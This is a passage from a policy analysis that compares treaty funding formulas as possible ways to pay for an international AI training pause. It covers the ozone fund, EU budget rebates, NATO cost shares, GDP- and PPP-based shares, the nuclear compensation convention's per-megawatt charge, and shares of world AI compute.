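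### Late money and weak currencies

Contributors to the ozone fund have paid most of what they owed over its lifetime. Russia and other former Soviet republics accounted for much of the early debt, because their economies collapsed just as the fund was starting. Unlike the UN, the fund can cope with late payment fairly easily. It finances projects that take years, so money that arrives late or goes unspent in one period can be used in the next. Money from earlier periods makes up 48 percent of the budget for 2027–2029. A pause fund would not have this flexibility if it owed each state a fixed sum every year.

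The fund also takes on some currency risk. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/2*, most payers could choose to pay for 2024–2026 in their own currencies, at the average exchange rate for the first half of 2023. Japan therefore owed 3.22 billion yen a year. By the first half of 2026 the yen had weakened, and this amount was worth 20.4 million dollars, 14 percent less than the original bill. Over the same period, the euro's rise made Germany's fixed amount worth about 8 percent more in dollars. In the illustrative fund, a similar fall in the yen would leave a shortfall of about 1.8 billion dollars a year. A treaty could avoid this by setting every bill in dollars, but its payers would then carry the risk, and a country's bill might become much larger in its own currency than the amount its parliament had approved.

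### The bills for a pause

The next table applies the ozone fund's method to 100 billion dollars a year. The first column of figures uses the Ozone Secretariat's current percentages for the 49 payers. The second adds China and keeps the 22 percent ceiling. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Payer | Present list | Present list and China |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 22.00 | 22.00 |
| China | 0 | 22.00 |
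| Japan | 12.64 | 9.07 |
| Germany | 10.38 | 7.45 |
| United Kingdom | 7.28 | 5.22 |
| France | 7.03 | 5.05 |
| Italy | 5.13 | 3.68 |
| Canada | 4.64 | 3.33 |
| Russia | 3.82 | 2.74 |
| Netherlands | 2.37 | 1.70 |
| The other 40 payers | 24.73 | 17.75 |

Adding one country to the list of payers shifts 22 billion dollars. Of the formula changes in the previous section, only a drastic cut in the ceiling changed a single country's bill by that much. Japan would owe 5.7 billion dollars more under the present list than under the UN's regular scale. It accepts a similar percentage increase in the ozone fund, but its whole bill there is about 24 million dollars. The illustrative fund would need about 570 times as much new money each year as the ozone fund collected in 2024–2026.

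If China joined the list of payers, Japan would save 3.6 billion dollars a year, but the United States would save nothing. Both China and the United States would pay the ceiling of 22 billion, and China's payment would go entirely towards lowering the bills of the other 48 payers. An American government would have political reasons to want China on the list, but no financial one. Without a ceiling, the United States would pay 34 billion a year if China stayed off the list and 26 billion if China joined, a saving of 8 billion. If the treaty's drafters wanted the United States to press for a longer list, they would have to raise the ceiling or remove it.

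### Rich payers and poor recipients

The ozone fund's list works because the countries with money are different from the countries with claims. An AI pause would not divide countries that way. The United States would probably lose the most, but under the ozone fund's design it could claim nothing. China would pay nothing and could claim for its AI companies. If China's award were 20 billion dollars a year, the United States would pay 4.4 billion of it. Congress seems very unlikely to approve that payment to a rival's AI industry, especially after American companies had stopped their training runs without compensation.

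China would have a respectable case for keeping its developing-country status. Its income per person is only about the world average, and its government could point out that the rich countries accepted the same bargain over ozone. But those countries had also used most of the CFCs, so it made sense to charge them for a problem they had largely caused. China is one of the two leading countries in frontier AI, so an argument from responsibility would put it near the top of a list of payers.

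The stronger defence of a fixed list is that it saves time. Governments created the ozone fund within three years of signing the treaty, and they have never had to renegotiate the list to refill it. In June 2026, almost five months before the parties agreed on a total, the Secretariat could already tell each payer its percentage share, so the parties at Kigali had only the total to negotiate. A pause might have to start quickly, and a conference that first debated whether South Korea is a developed country could easily take too long.

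I think this argument is right that a fixed list is valuable, but it does not support using this particular list. The negotiators of 1990 could use development status because most of them already agreed on which countries were developed. There is no such agreement about China now, so reusing the old categories would bring that dispute into the pause treaty, where much more money would depend on it. The treaty would be quicker to negotiate if its test gave an acceptable answer for China and the United States from the start.

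### Other tests for the list

The simplest alternative is to charge every country whose income per person is above the world average. South Korea, Singapore and the rich Gulf states would join the list, while Tajikistan, Ukraine and Uzbekistan would leave it. China would again be a difficult case. In the income figures behind the current UN scale, it was two dollars per person below the threshold, and crossing it would have meant a bill of about 22 billion dollars. The next set of figures would probably put China on the list. Phasing in its contribution over several years would make the increase less abrupt, but the other payers would have to cover the difference in the meantime.

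Under a compute threshold, every state with more than a set amount of AI computing capacity would pay, whatever its income. The threshold would have to apply to each country's total capacity. The ozone test counted chemicals per person, which helped a populous country like China qualify as a recipient, and a test of chips per person could do the same. A threshold on total capacity would include China and the United States without any debate about which countries count as developing. But it would also give countries near the threshold a reason to hide chips or stop building data centres, and it would exempt rich countries that have few chips but would enjoy the same safety as everyone else.

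The narrowest test would charge only the states that host a developer of frontier AI. If those were just the United States and China, and they split the bill in proportion to their UN percentages with no ceiling, they would owe 52.4 and 47.6 billion dollars respectively. As under the MIRI draft, the payers would also be the main claimants. States would still argue over who counts as a host. Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London and an American parent company, so Britain and the United States could each say that the other was the host.

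A combined test, under which a state would pay if it were either rich or above the compute threshold, would avoid the worst of these gaps. If this added China and South Korea to the present 49 payers, then with the 22 percent ceiling South Korea would owe about 2.9 billion dollars and Japan's bill would fall to 8.6 billion. The treaty could name the first payers, so that collection could begin at once, and reapply the test every three years. The ozone treaty has no such review, so it still bills Tajikistan but not Singapore.

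## National income shares in the EU budget and NATO

Under a national-income rule, every state would pay the same percentage of its income, so negotiators would not have to argue over which countries count as developed. The European Union comes closest to this. Its 27 members fund most of its budget by each contributing the same percentage of their gross national income (GNI).

### One rate for 27 countries

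The EU's budget has to balance. Each year its officials add up the planned spending and subtract what other sources bring in, such as customs duties. The members pay the rest in proportion to their incomes:

rate = (spending − other revenue) ÷ total GNI of all members

The European Commission, the EU's executive, put that total at 19,259 billion euros for 2026. Later tables from the Council of the EU (2026), where national ministers meet, give 19,278 billion. At a rate of 1 percent, Sweden would owe 6.57 billion euros, Romania 4.04 billion and Portugal 3.07 billion. If the EU had to raise only 96.4 billion, the rate would be half a percent and each country would pay half as much.

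According to the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, members also pay two smaller charges, one based on value added tax (VAT) and one on unrecycled plastic packaging. The VAT charge also depends partly on income, because the EU counts a country's VAT base only up to half of its GNI. Portugal's VAT base exceeds that limit, so it pays on a slightly smaller base. National contributions total about 0.80 percent of GNI, according to The Irish Times' *António Costa revives EU digital tax proposal in bid to reach agreement* (2026).

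The single rate would suit a pause fund because it can rise without anyone renegotiating the shares, as it does in the EU when customs revenue falls or spending rises. If the losses from a pause turned out to be 120 billion dollars a year instead of 100 billion, every bill would rise by a fifth. Payers would want some limit on this commitment. The EU caps the total it may call on at 2 percent of its members' combined GNI, which includes a temporary 0.6 points to cover the debt from the pandemic recovery fund.

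### The British rebate

European governments have objected to being large net payers, but rarely to paying in proportion to income. Britain was the first to complain. Farm subsidies took up most of the European Community's spending in the 1970s and early 1980s, and Britain had a small farm sector, so it paid a large net sum although it was not one of the richer members.

Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, argued about this with the other leaders for almost five years. At Fontainebleau in June 1984 they agreed that any member with an excessive burden for its level of prosperity could receive a correction. Only Britain got a permanent formula, though:

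rebate = 66% × (Britain's share of VAT payments − Britain's share of spending) × total spending in member states

The formula used VAT because the GNI contribution did not exist until 1988, so the income rule had an exception from the start.

Suppose the EU spent 60 billion euros in its member states, and Britain made 15 percent of the VAT payments but received 8 percent of the spending. The gap of 7 percentage points would be worth 4.2 billion euros. Britain would get back 66 percent of that, or about 2.8 billion, and bear the remaining 1.4 billion.

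The other members had to cover Britain's rebate, and they soon argued about that too. Germany was already the largest net payer, so it paid only two-thirds of its normal share. From 2002 Germany, the Netherlands, Austria and Sweden each paid only a quarter of their normal shares, which left France and Italy with the largest parts of the bill. The rebate ended when Britain left the EU's budget after 2020.

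A country's net position depends heavily on which items are counted. The Bundesbank's calculation leaves out aid to countries outside the EU, as well as the EU's administrative costs, because these costs can't sensibly be assigned to particular countries. A net position also excludes what a country's exporters earn from the common market. In a pause fund, the same calculation would leave out the safety a state gets from the pause, which is the reason most states would pay.

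### Reductions without a formula

By the time Britain left, other governments had also obtained discounts. The EU's December 2020 decision on its revenue cuts five countries' GNI contributions by a fixed amount each year from 2021 to 2027. In 2020 prices, Germany saves 3.67 billion euros a year, the Netherlands 1.92 billion, Sweden 1.07 billion, Austria 565 million and Denmark 377 million. All 27 members cover the total of 7.6 billion a year in proportion to their incomes, so the five pay for part of their own discounts.

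No formula produced these amounts. Chancellor Friedrich Merz says that Germany provides roughly a quarter of the EU's money and gets back only about 8 percent in direct funding, according to Report's *Boycott of negotiations, deep divisions* (2026). If the British formula applied to Germany and the EU spent 150 billion euros a year in its member states, Germany's rebate would be around 17 billion euros, more than four times its present reduction. Finland also pays in more than it receives but has no reduction.

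The five got their discounts because the EU can adopt a seven-year budget only if every member agrees. A large contributor can therefore refuse to agree until the others lower its bill. Members renegotiate the discounts with each budget, and the current ones expire at the end of 2027.

In July 2025, the Commission proposed to let them lapse. Its proposed budget for 2028–2034 was 1.76 trillion euros in 2025 prices, which it calculated as 1.26 percent of the members' combined GNI. The European Commission's *Own resources* (2025) presented five new sources of revenue as a way to hold down national contributions, including a yearly charge of up to 750,000 euros on companies with a turnover above 100 million euros.

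Neither idea has fared well. Heads of government left the rebates unresolved at their December 2025 meeting, according to Agence Europe's *Rebates put on hold in negotiations for MFF 2028-2034* (2025), and in June 2026 Agence Europe still called their future a sensitive issue. In August 2026 Germany, Denmark, the Netherlands, Austria, Finland and Sweden demanded cuts of "several hundred billion Euros" to the budget, according to Aris's *Six net contributors demand hundreds of billions off the EU's next budget* (2026). Germany and several other governments also opposed the charge on companies.

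António Costa, who chairs the leaders' meetings, proposed a compromise in November that cut the total to 1.58 trillion euros and replaced the company charge with a 3 percent tax on revenue from online advertising, digital marketplaces and the sale of users' data. The tax would apply to companies with a worldwide turnover above 750 million euros and more than 50 million in digital revenue from the EU. The Commission had earlier estimated that such a tax would raise about 5 billion euros a year, or around 2 percent of the yearly spending in Costa's plan. National contributions would rise slightly to 0.82 percent of GNI.

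Finance ministers like the tax because it raises money without renegotiating the national shares. But it would need the consent of all 27 governments, and a similar proposal failed in 2019. Costa says the tax is not aimed at any particular country, but the US government may not believe him, since many of the largest digital companies are American.

The leaders met on 26 November and ended their talks without agreement early the next morning. Seven governments, including Germany and the Netherlands, boycotted the smaller consultations Costa had proposed, which they saw as an attempt to split the group. Merz said Germany would insist on keeping corrections to national contributions and doubted that new EU taxes would raise much. The Dutch government also wants to keep its discount, according to 24 Chasa's *Нидерландия настоява за още съкращения в следващия седемгодишен бюджет на ЕС*. The leaders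 are due to try again on 17 December.

A pause treaty that needed unanimous renewal every few years would encourage the same behaviour. The stakes would be higher, because a state that blocked the renewal of a pause fund could end the pause, while blocking the EU's budget delays some roads and research grants. The drafters could reduce this danger by making the payment formula permanent and letting the parties vote only on the total.

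### An American discount at NATO

NATO, the military alliance of 32 North American and European states, has also departed from income shares for its richest member. The allies jointly fund the alliance's headquarters, command structure and shared facilities. For 2026 they agreed a civil budget of 528.2 million euros and a military budget of 2.42 billion euros, according to NATO (2025). The investment programme, which funds things like airfields and communications, brings the total to around 5.3 billion euros.

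The formula for dividing these costs is based on GNI and several other factors. Until 2020, the United States' share was about 22 percent. Donald Trump had complained for years that the European allies were not paying enough, and shortly before a summit in December 2019 they offered to lower the American share. The new formula for 2021–2024 cut it to about 16 percent, the same as Germany's. *NATO’s direct funding arrangements*, published by SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict, describes the new formula as a response to American pressure.

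The United States and Germany have paid equal shares ever since. NATO's *Cost share arrangements* (2023) set both at 16.1964 percent after Finland joined. Full Fact's *How much does the US contribute to NATO?* reports that both then paid 15.9 percent until the end of 2025 and have paid 14.9 percent since. Yet the American economy is about six times as large as the German one. If NATO charged its members in proportion to income, the United States would owe roughly half the total.

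The allies could afford this generosity because seven percentage points of NATO's common budget come to less than 400 million euros a year, a small sum compared with what the European members spend on their own forces. The United States also makes most of its contribution to European defence outside the common budget. By contrast, if the United States negotiated a cut of the same proportion, about a third, from a plain income share of the illustrative pause fund, the other payers would have to find another 8 billion dollars a year, and they would not receive American military support in return.

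The discount did not guarantee American payment either. Before NATO's 2026 summit in Ankara, Pete Hegseth, head of the US Department of Defense, said that the country's "annual NATO dues" would depend on whether other members met their military spending targets. According to *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit?*, published by the Washington research centre CSIS, he may have meant the contributions to common funding. If so, the United States was threatening to withhold its share even though the allies had already cut that share by a third to satisfy American demands.

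### Plain income shares for a pause fund

To apply the rule to the whole world, we can measure income by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything produced inside a country's borders. Unlike GNI, GDP leaves out what residents earn abroad, but the two are close for most large economies. The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) puts world GDP in 2026 at 126.3 trillion dollars, so a fund of 100 billion dollars would need a rate of 0.079 percent, or 79 cents for every thousand dollars of output.

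The IMF's April edition also gives a world total at purchasing power parity (PPP), 222.8 trillion dollars. PPP converts each country's output at the exchange rate that would make the same goods cost the same everywhere. A haircut costs far less in India than in the United States, so India's output is much larger at PPP than at market rates.

The table shows the bills under both methods, with the UN scale for comparison, in billions of dollars a year.

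| Payer | GDP at market rates | GDP at PPP | UN scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.2 | 14.3 | 22.0 |
| EU | 17.8 | about 14 | about 22 |
| China | 16.4 | 19.5 | 20.0 |
| India | 3.6 | 8.6 | 1.1 |
| Japan | 3.5 | 3.1 | 6.9 |
| All others | 33.5 | about 41 | about 28 |

The national figures are the IMF's October 2025 projections, reproduced in Statistics Times' *Projected GDP Ranking* (2026) and Farming Portal's *The World's Largest Economies in 2026*. World totals have risen since, so the table slightly understates the national shares, by about half a point for the United States. The EU's share at market rates comes from the Commission's GNI figure, converted to dollars.

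At market rates, the United States would pay 3.2 billion dollars more under the plain income rule than under the UN scale, almost entirely because the income rule has no ceiling. India would pay more than three times as much, mainly because it would lose its low-income discount. The poorest countries' payments would rise drastically. Bangladesh, for example, would owe 460 million dollars a year instead of 10 million.

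China and Japan would pay less than on the UN scale, partly because they would no longer make up for other countries' discounts and the ceiling on the American share. But more than half of the difference comes from the age of the UN's data. China had 18.4 percent of world income in the years behind the current UN scale and has about 16 percent of world output at 2026 exchange rates. Japan's share has fallen from 5.5 to about 3.5 percent, largely because the yen has weakened, although a little of the apparent drop reflects Japanese earnings abroad that GDP leaves out. A UN scale built on current figures would reduce both countries' bills even if the General Assembly kept every discount.

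The EU would pay about 4 billion dollars less than under the UN scale. Under a plain income rule, the total would be the same whether the EU paid as a bloc or its members paid separately. With a ceiling, the total could differ, because the bloc might reach the limit when none of its members did.

A pause fund with contributions based on national income would soon face the complaint Britain made about the EU budget, that it paid in much more than it got back. If the fund compensated only the United States and China, all the other states would pay about 58 billion dollars between them and receive nothing. A rebate on the British model would return 66 percent of that money to them, or almost 39 billion, which the United States and China would have to replace. Those two countries would then fund about 80 percent of their own compensation.

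The EU can tolerate rebates because most of its members both pay and receive, so the difference between the two amounts is modest for all but a few. A compensation fund is meant to move money from payers to claimants, so the treaty would have to rule out rebates from the start, and its drafters would need to persuade the payers that they are buying safety.

### Which exchange rate

Using PPP instead of market rates would raise China's bill from 16.4 to 19.5 billion dollars. PPP more than doubles the measured size of China's economy, from 20.7 to 43.5 trillion dollars, but it also enlarges the economies of India, Indonesia and most other developing countries, and so raises the world total by 76 percent. China's share therefore grows by only about a fifth.

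The effect on the United States is much larger. Its output is the same under both methods, because the dollar is the reference currency, but the world total grows, so its bill would drop by almost 11 billion dollars. China would become the largest single payer, with a bill more than a third higher than the American one.

China would cover less than a third of what the United States would save. India's bill would rise by 5 billion dollars and those of the other developing countries by several billion more. India would pay 0.19 percent of its output at market rates, about four times the rate for the United States. It would be hard to argue that such a rule follows capacity to pay.

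Defenders of PPP argue that it measures the real resources a government commands. A Chinese or Indian ministry pays its soldiers and teachers in local currency at local prices, so its budget goes further than a conversion into dollars suggests. PPP figures also change less from year to year. A country's real economy does not shrink by a tenth when its currency falls by 10 percent. Under market rates, a country could also lower its contribution by keeping its currency undervalued.

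These are good reasons to use PPP for comparing living standards or military strength, but they carry less weight for a compensation fund, which needs money it can pass on to other countries. To contribute a billion dollars, India has to buy them at the market exchange rate, and low prices at home do not make them cheaper. Market rates are the better basis for the fund, and averaging them over several years, as the UN does, would smooth out most of the volatility.

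PPP figures also have the weakness of resting on price surveys, which statisticians sometimes revise drastically. In 2007 new survey results cut the estimated size of China's economy at PPP by about 40 percent. A revision that large today would take almost 7 billion dollars off China's bill in the illustrative fund and divide it among the other contributors.

A compromise between GDP at market rates and GDP at PPP has a precedent in the IMF's formula for members' quotas, which determine how much money each country puts at its disposal. The formula uses a blend of 60 percent market-rate GDP and 40 percent PPP GDP, alongside other measures. If the illustrative fund used this blend alone, the United States would owe 20.8 billion dollars, China 17.6 billion and India 5.6 billion. An American negotiator would like this result, because the United States would owe less than under the UN scale without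 needing a ceiling. India would have the strongest reason to refuse, since it would owe five times as much as under the UN scale.

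## The nuclear compensation convention and contributions by installed capacity

Income-based rules do not account for how much of the restricted technology a state holds. The closest existing model for a charge that does is the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage, a treaty adopted under the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1997 and in force since 2015. If the damage from a nuclear accident exceeds the sum guaranteed by the country where it happened, the other members help compensate the victims. Most of each member's contribution depends on the capacity of its reactors.

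The Convention compensates people harmed by a technology, not states that give it up. Its members keep running their reactors and selling the electricity, so they can treat contributions as a cost of having nuclear power. Under a pause, a state would instead owe money for chips whose most profitable use it had just agreed to stop. The Convention can therefore help with measuring contributions, but not with deciding who deserves compensation.

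The *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* provides money in two layers. Under Article III, the country where the accident happens (the Installation State) must make at least 300 million special drawing rights (SDRs) available. The SDR, the International Monetary Fund's unit of account, was worth about £1.06 in early 2026, so the first layer is about £320 million. If claims exceed it, all members contribute to a second layer, the international fund, which they pay into only after an accident.

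### A price per megawatt

Article IV sets the contributions. Its text appears on the IAEA's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage (CSC)* web page, beside a calculator that lets governments try out different memberships. Each member adds up the thermal power of its reactors, meaning the heat they can produce, in megawatts. One megawatt is one unit, and each unit costs 300 SDRs. The members then raise a further tenth of the combined reactor charges, which they divide by their rates on the UN scale:

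contribution = 300 × own units + (own UN rate ÷ all members' UN rates) × 10% × 300 × all members' units

Because the tenth comes on top, the reactor charges supply ten-elevenths of the money, or about 91 percent, before any cap.

A large reactor with 3,000 megawatts of thermal power adds 900,000 SDRs, a little under a million pounds, to its country's contribution after an accident. This is tiny compared with the cost of building the reactor, so the charge gives nobody much reason to build fewer reactors or to hide one.

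The formula is based on reactors' installed capacity, regardless of how much they are used. A reactor enters the calculation when its operator first loads fuel and leaves it only when the operator has permanently removed the fuel and stored it safely. A reactor that stands idle for years with fuel in its core therefore adds as much to a member's contribution as one of the same capacity running at full power. Other nuclear plants, such as those that reprocess fuel, do not count, although the fund also covers accidents in them. Members report their own reactors to the IAEA, which is workable because reactors are so hard to conceal.

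The Convention sets a fixed charge per unit of installed nuclear capacity, so the fund's total depends on how many units its members have. The UN, the ozone fund and the EU instead divide an agreed total among their members. When a country with reactors joins the Convention, the fund grows and the charge on other members' reactors stays the same. A pause fund that had to raise a set sum would need to convert each country's units into a percentage of that sum.

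The convention also caps each member's share of the total at its UN rate plus 8 percentage points. For the United States, with a UN rate of 22 percent, the limit is 30 percent. The cap does not apply to the Installation State, which pays its full contribution. For other members, the cap rises by one point when the members' total reactor capacity reaches 625,000 units and by another point for each further 75,000. At a million units, the American limit would be 36 percent.

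According to the IAEA, the cap is for the early years, when one or two states with many reactors might otherwise have had to provide too much of the money. Unlike the ceilings at the UN and in the ozone fund, this cap doesn't increase what the other payers owe, so the fund is smaller and victims receive less.

### An example with three states

Suppose the only members are three invented states. Arvia has a large reactor fleet, Belmark has a fleet half that size, and Corin has no reactors. The table shows their contributions in millions of SDRs.

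| | Arvia | Belmark | Corin | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor capacity, units | 200,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 300,000 |
| UN rate, percent | 20 | 8 | 2 | 30 |
| Charge on reactors | 60.0 | 30.0 | 0 | 90.0 |
| Part divided by UN rate | 6.0 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 9.0 |
| Contribution before the cap | 66.0 | 32.4 | 0.6 | 99.0 |
| Cap, percent of total | 28 | 16 | 10 | |
| Cap, amount | 27.7 | 15.8 | 9.9 | |

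Arvia pays 300 SDRs for each of its 200,000 units, or 60 million SDRs. The reactor charges for all three states total 90 million, so the states must raise another 9 million in proportion to their UN rates. Arvia's rate is 20 percent and the three rates add up to 30 percent, so it pays two-thirds of the 9 million, or 6 million. Its total contribution before the cap is 66 million SDRs.

If the accident happens in Belmark, Belmark pays its full 32.4 million, the cap cuts Arvia's contribution to 27.7 million, and Corin pays 0.6 million. The fund has 60.7 million to distribute instead of 99 million. If the accident happens in Arvia, Arvia pays its full 66 million, the cap reduces Belmark's contribution, and the fund has 82.4 million. Victims of an accident in Arvia would have almost 22 million more to share because the cap would not apply to the biggest contributor. The effect is unusually strong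 here because, with only three members, one member can account for a large part of the total.

### Why states without reactors pay

The Convention had to attract the United States and many states without reactors, which had stayed out of the earlier nuclear liability treaties. Nuclear Engineering International reported soon after the Convention's adoption that many of those without reactors felt the older treaties gave them too little protection against an accident in another country.

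Mixing the two measures makes sense for such a membership. Reactors create the danger, and a state with many of them is the most likely to need the other members' help, so the reactor charge works much like an insurance premium. Corin creates no such danger, but an accident elsewhere could still harm its people. Half of the fund is reserved for damage outside the Installation State, unless that state has itself provided at least 600 million SDRs. A small payment based on national income is a fair price for this protection. The payment also fits the preamble's appeal to "international partnership and solidarity", as printed in the UK government's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (2025). The poorest states get the protection free, because a country without reactors that pays the UN's minimum rate owes nothing.

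At a conference in Vienna on 13 January 2026, the members adopted by consensus an amendment that would exempt every state without reactors from even the small payment. The text, in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Amendment to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (2026), describes this as "a more equitable allocation of financial burden". The amendment will take effect only when every member has ratified it, and Britain had not done so by April.

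The amendment involves very little money. Only two current members, Benin and Montenegro, have no reactors, and together they would owe 3,756 SDRs, or about £4,000, after an accident (Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, *Explanatory Memorandum on an Amendment to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation*, 2026). Benin was the only member that did not attend the conference. The British government supports the amendment mainly because the obligation to pay may put off new members, especially countries that plan to build reactors and could join before they have any.

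Under the amendment, a country's contribution would jump when it built its first reactor. If Corin built a 2-megawatt research reactor, it would owe only 600 SDRs for the reactor itself, but it would also lose its exemption and owe about 600,000 SDRs more for its share of the tenth. Ghana and Morocco, which have research reactors but no nuclear power stations, would continue to pay, while Montenegro would stop.

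For a pause fund, I think the original rule is better than the amended one. The nuclear fund can exempt these states with little loss because they contribute almost nothing. In a fund of 100 billion dollars, the part divided by UN rates would be about 9 billion a year, and rich states without large data centres would also benefit from the added safety. Still, the members' experience shows that a small charge can keep countries out of a treaty if they see no reason to owe it.

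### Twelve members and an unused fund

The Convention's members are Argentina, Benin, Canada, Ghana, India, Japan, Montenegro, Morocco, Romania, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United Kingdom joined most recently, on 1 January 2026. China, France, Russia and South Korea have large reactor fleets but are not members. Most of western Europe relies on an older pair of treaties, the Paris and Brussels conventions.

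Poland and Lithuania want to join the convention. They need the EU's permission because part of the convention falls within the EU's exclusive powers, as the European Parliament's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage and its amendment* explains. The European Commission has proposed giving permission, but neither the Parliament nor the Council had taken a position by early August 2026, according to the legislative tracker BILL's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage and its amendment* (2026).

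The fund would provide about £120 million for an accident, of which Britain would pay £6.6 million, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (2025). The cap on individual contributions is probably already reducing the total. The Convention could not come into force until its members had 400,000 units of installed nuclear capacity, and that capacity alone would produce 132 million SDRs, or about £140 million, if no contribution were capped.

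Even with the first layer, £120 million is a small sum for a nuclear disaster. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan has reached tens of billions of dollars. The illustrative pause fund would need about 600 times as much as the nuclear fund, and would need it every year.

No accident appears to have triggered the fund so far. Fukushima happened four years before the Convention came into force. At a later meeting of the members, Anthony Wetherall, a senior lawyer at the IAEA, said that their regular meetings helped them prepare to use the fund "should it ever be needed". So governments have promised to contribute under the formula, but none has yet had to ask its parliament for the money. With a pause fund, they would receive the first bill within a year.

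The Convention also attracts members by offering legal protection. Victims can claim only against the nuclear plant's operator, and only in the courts of one country. After Fukushima, people sued both the operator and the reactor's vendor in the United States, because it then had no liability treaty with Japan. The claims failed, but they took almost ten years and cost a great deal in legal fees, according to a British government note to the UK Parliament. Companies that build reactors abroad want protection from such lawsuits, and in return their governments accept that they may have to pay into the fund. The MIRI draft would offer access to AI chips only to members, which could similarly make contributions to a pause fund easier to accept.

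The treaty needed at least five members as well as the 400,000 units, and it met both conditions only when Japan joined in 2015, more than 17 years after it was adopted. The threshold protects early members from paying into a fund that the main holders of the technology have not joined. For a pause that has to begin quickly, such a threshold would work only if the United States and China were among the first to ratify.

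### Passing the American bill to suppliers

The Convention makes governments responsible for the contributions, but a government can recover the money at home. Britain's Treasury has accepted any British contribution as a public liability. The United States decided in 2007 that its nuclear suppliers should pay instead, so its law falls between an assessment on states and a levy collected directly from companies.

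Under the Energy Independence and Security Act, nuclear suppliers would pay the U.S. government premiums equal to what it owed the international fund after certain accidents outside the United States, as the U.S. Department of Energy's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage Proposed Rulemaking* (2015) describes. The premiums are retrospective, so a company owes nothing until an accident happens. Congress had already used retrospective premiums in the Price-Anderson Act, under which the operators of American nuclear power plants pay most of the cost of insuring one another.

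The law requires the Secretary of Energy to divide the cost among companies using a "risk-informed assessment formula". Such a formula would base charges on the danger each company's business adds, not only on its sales. For example, a firm that made reactor vessels for foreign plants could owe more than one that sold the same value of lighting. The U.S. Code set a deadline of December 2010 for the first formula and required a new decision every five years.

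The department first asked for comments in 2010. The industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), objected to both the basic idea and the details. NEI (2010) urged the department to consider the harm of making domestic suppliers bear the American contribution, and pointed to the many complex questions still open. Its members' complaint was understandable, because an American exporter would carry a liability that a foreign competitor might not have, even if both supplied the same plant.

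The U.S. Department of Energy published a draft rule, *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage Contingent Cost Allocation* (2014), in December 2014, four years after the deadline. The department extended the comment period in March 2015. In April, the Contractors International Group on Nuclear Liability (2015), which represents major American suppliers, submitted further comments on what it called "complicated issues". The department does not appear to have issued a final rule, although the requirement is still in the U.S. Code.

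If an accident abroad triggered the fund now, the United States would owe its contribution under the treaty even if it had no way to collect the money from suppliers. Without a formula for charging them, taxpayers would have to pay, at least at first.

The Convention does not measure risk, so it avoids the problem that has held up the American rule. A country contributes the same amount per megawatt for an old reactor with a poor safety record as for a new one with the best protection available. This is unfair to careful operators, but it gave governments a formula they could agree on and calculate quickly. Negotiators who wanted to charge for AI capacity would also have to choose between counting chips and judging how dangerous each company's use of them is.

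## Shares of world AI compute

Counting chips is easier than judging how dangerous each company's use of them is, but chips, unlike megawatts of reactor heat, are not all equivalent. One of Google's recent AI chips can do more than twice as much arithmetic per second as an Nvidia H100, so a compute-share rule needs a common unit. It also needs a way to assign each chip to a state, because a chip's site, owner and user may be in three different countries. Most public data on AI compute comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry.

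### Turning chips into H100-equivalents

Epoch AI compares chips by their peak speed at 8-bit operations, a fast, low-precision kind of arithmetic that AI models use heavily:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (chip's peak speed ÷ H100's peak speed)

Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch uses 16-bit speed for chips that can't do 8-bit arithmetic.

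Counting 8-bit operations leaves out memory, the connections between chips and software quality, which also affect a chip's usefulness. In November 2026 Epoch published another index, which estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when it runs a finished model on long tasks. World capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year on the new index but 2.6-fold in 8-bit operations, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, its main recent generation, had about 73 percent of world capacity on the new index in mid-2026 but only 50 percent of the 8-bit computing power, according to the Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). American export controls keep Blackwell chips out of China, except for smuggled ones, so the American share would probably be higher on the new index.

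The older unit, peak speed, suits a pause better because it is closer to what the treaty would limit. The MIRI draft restricts training, not the running of existing models. The new index also depends more on assumptions. When Epoch tested it with Kimi K3, a Chinese model, Nvidia's GB300 chip handled only about half the predicted load.

### How much of the world's compute is Chinese

China's share of world AI compute ranges from about 5 to 18 percent, depending on what one counts, which would change its contribution to the illustrative fund by up to 13 billion dollars a year.

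| Measure | China's share, percent |
|---|---|
| Computing power by destination, 2022 to mid-2026 | about 10 |
| Number of chips by destination, 2022 to mid-2026 | 18 |
| Computing power by owner, end of 2025 | just over 5 |
| Computing power by owner, with smuggled chips | about 8 |
| Electrical power by owner | about 11 |

Since 2022, 72 percent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch combined customs records with data on domestic production to make these estimates. The remaining 18 percent went to the rest of the world, according to *Chart of the Week*, a Banyan Hill investment newsletter that summarises the same data. China's share is much higher by number of chips because its chips are slower on average.

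To estimate who owns the world's AI chips, Epoch AI starts with total sales, which it estimates from company accounts, analysts and press reports. It then divides the chips among owners using chip makers' disclosures and reports of large purchases. Many of these numbers are uncertain, so it runs a simulation that draws them at random thousands of times and reports the median. Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) found that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google alone had about 25 percent, or 5 million H100-equivalents, which implies a world stock of around 20 million. Epoch calculates that the five American "hyperscalers" that build the largest data centres (Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together owned 71 percent, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

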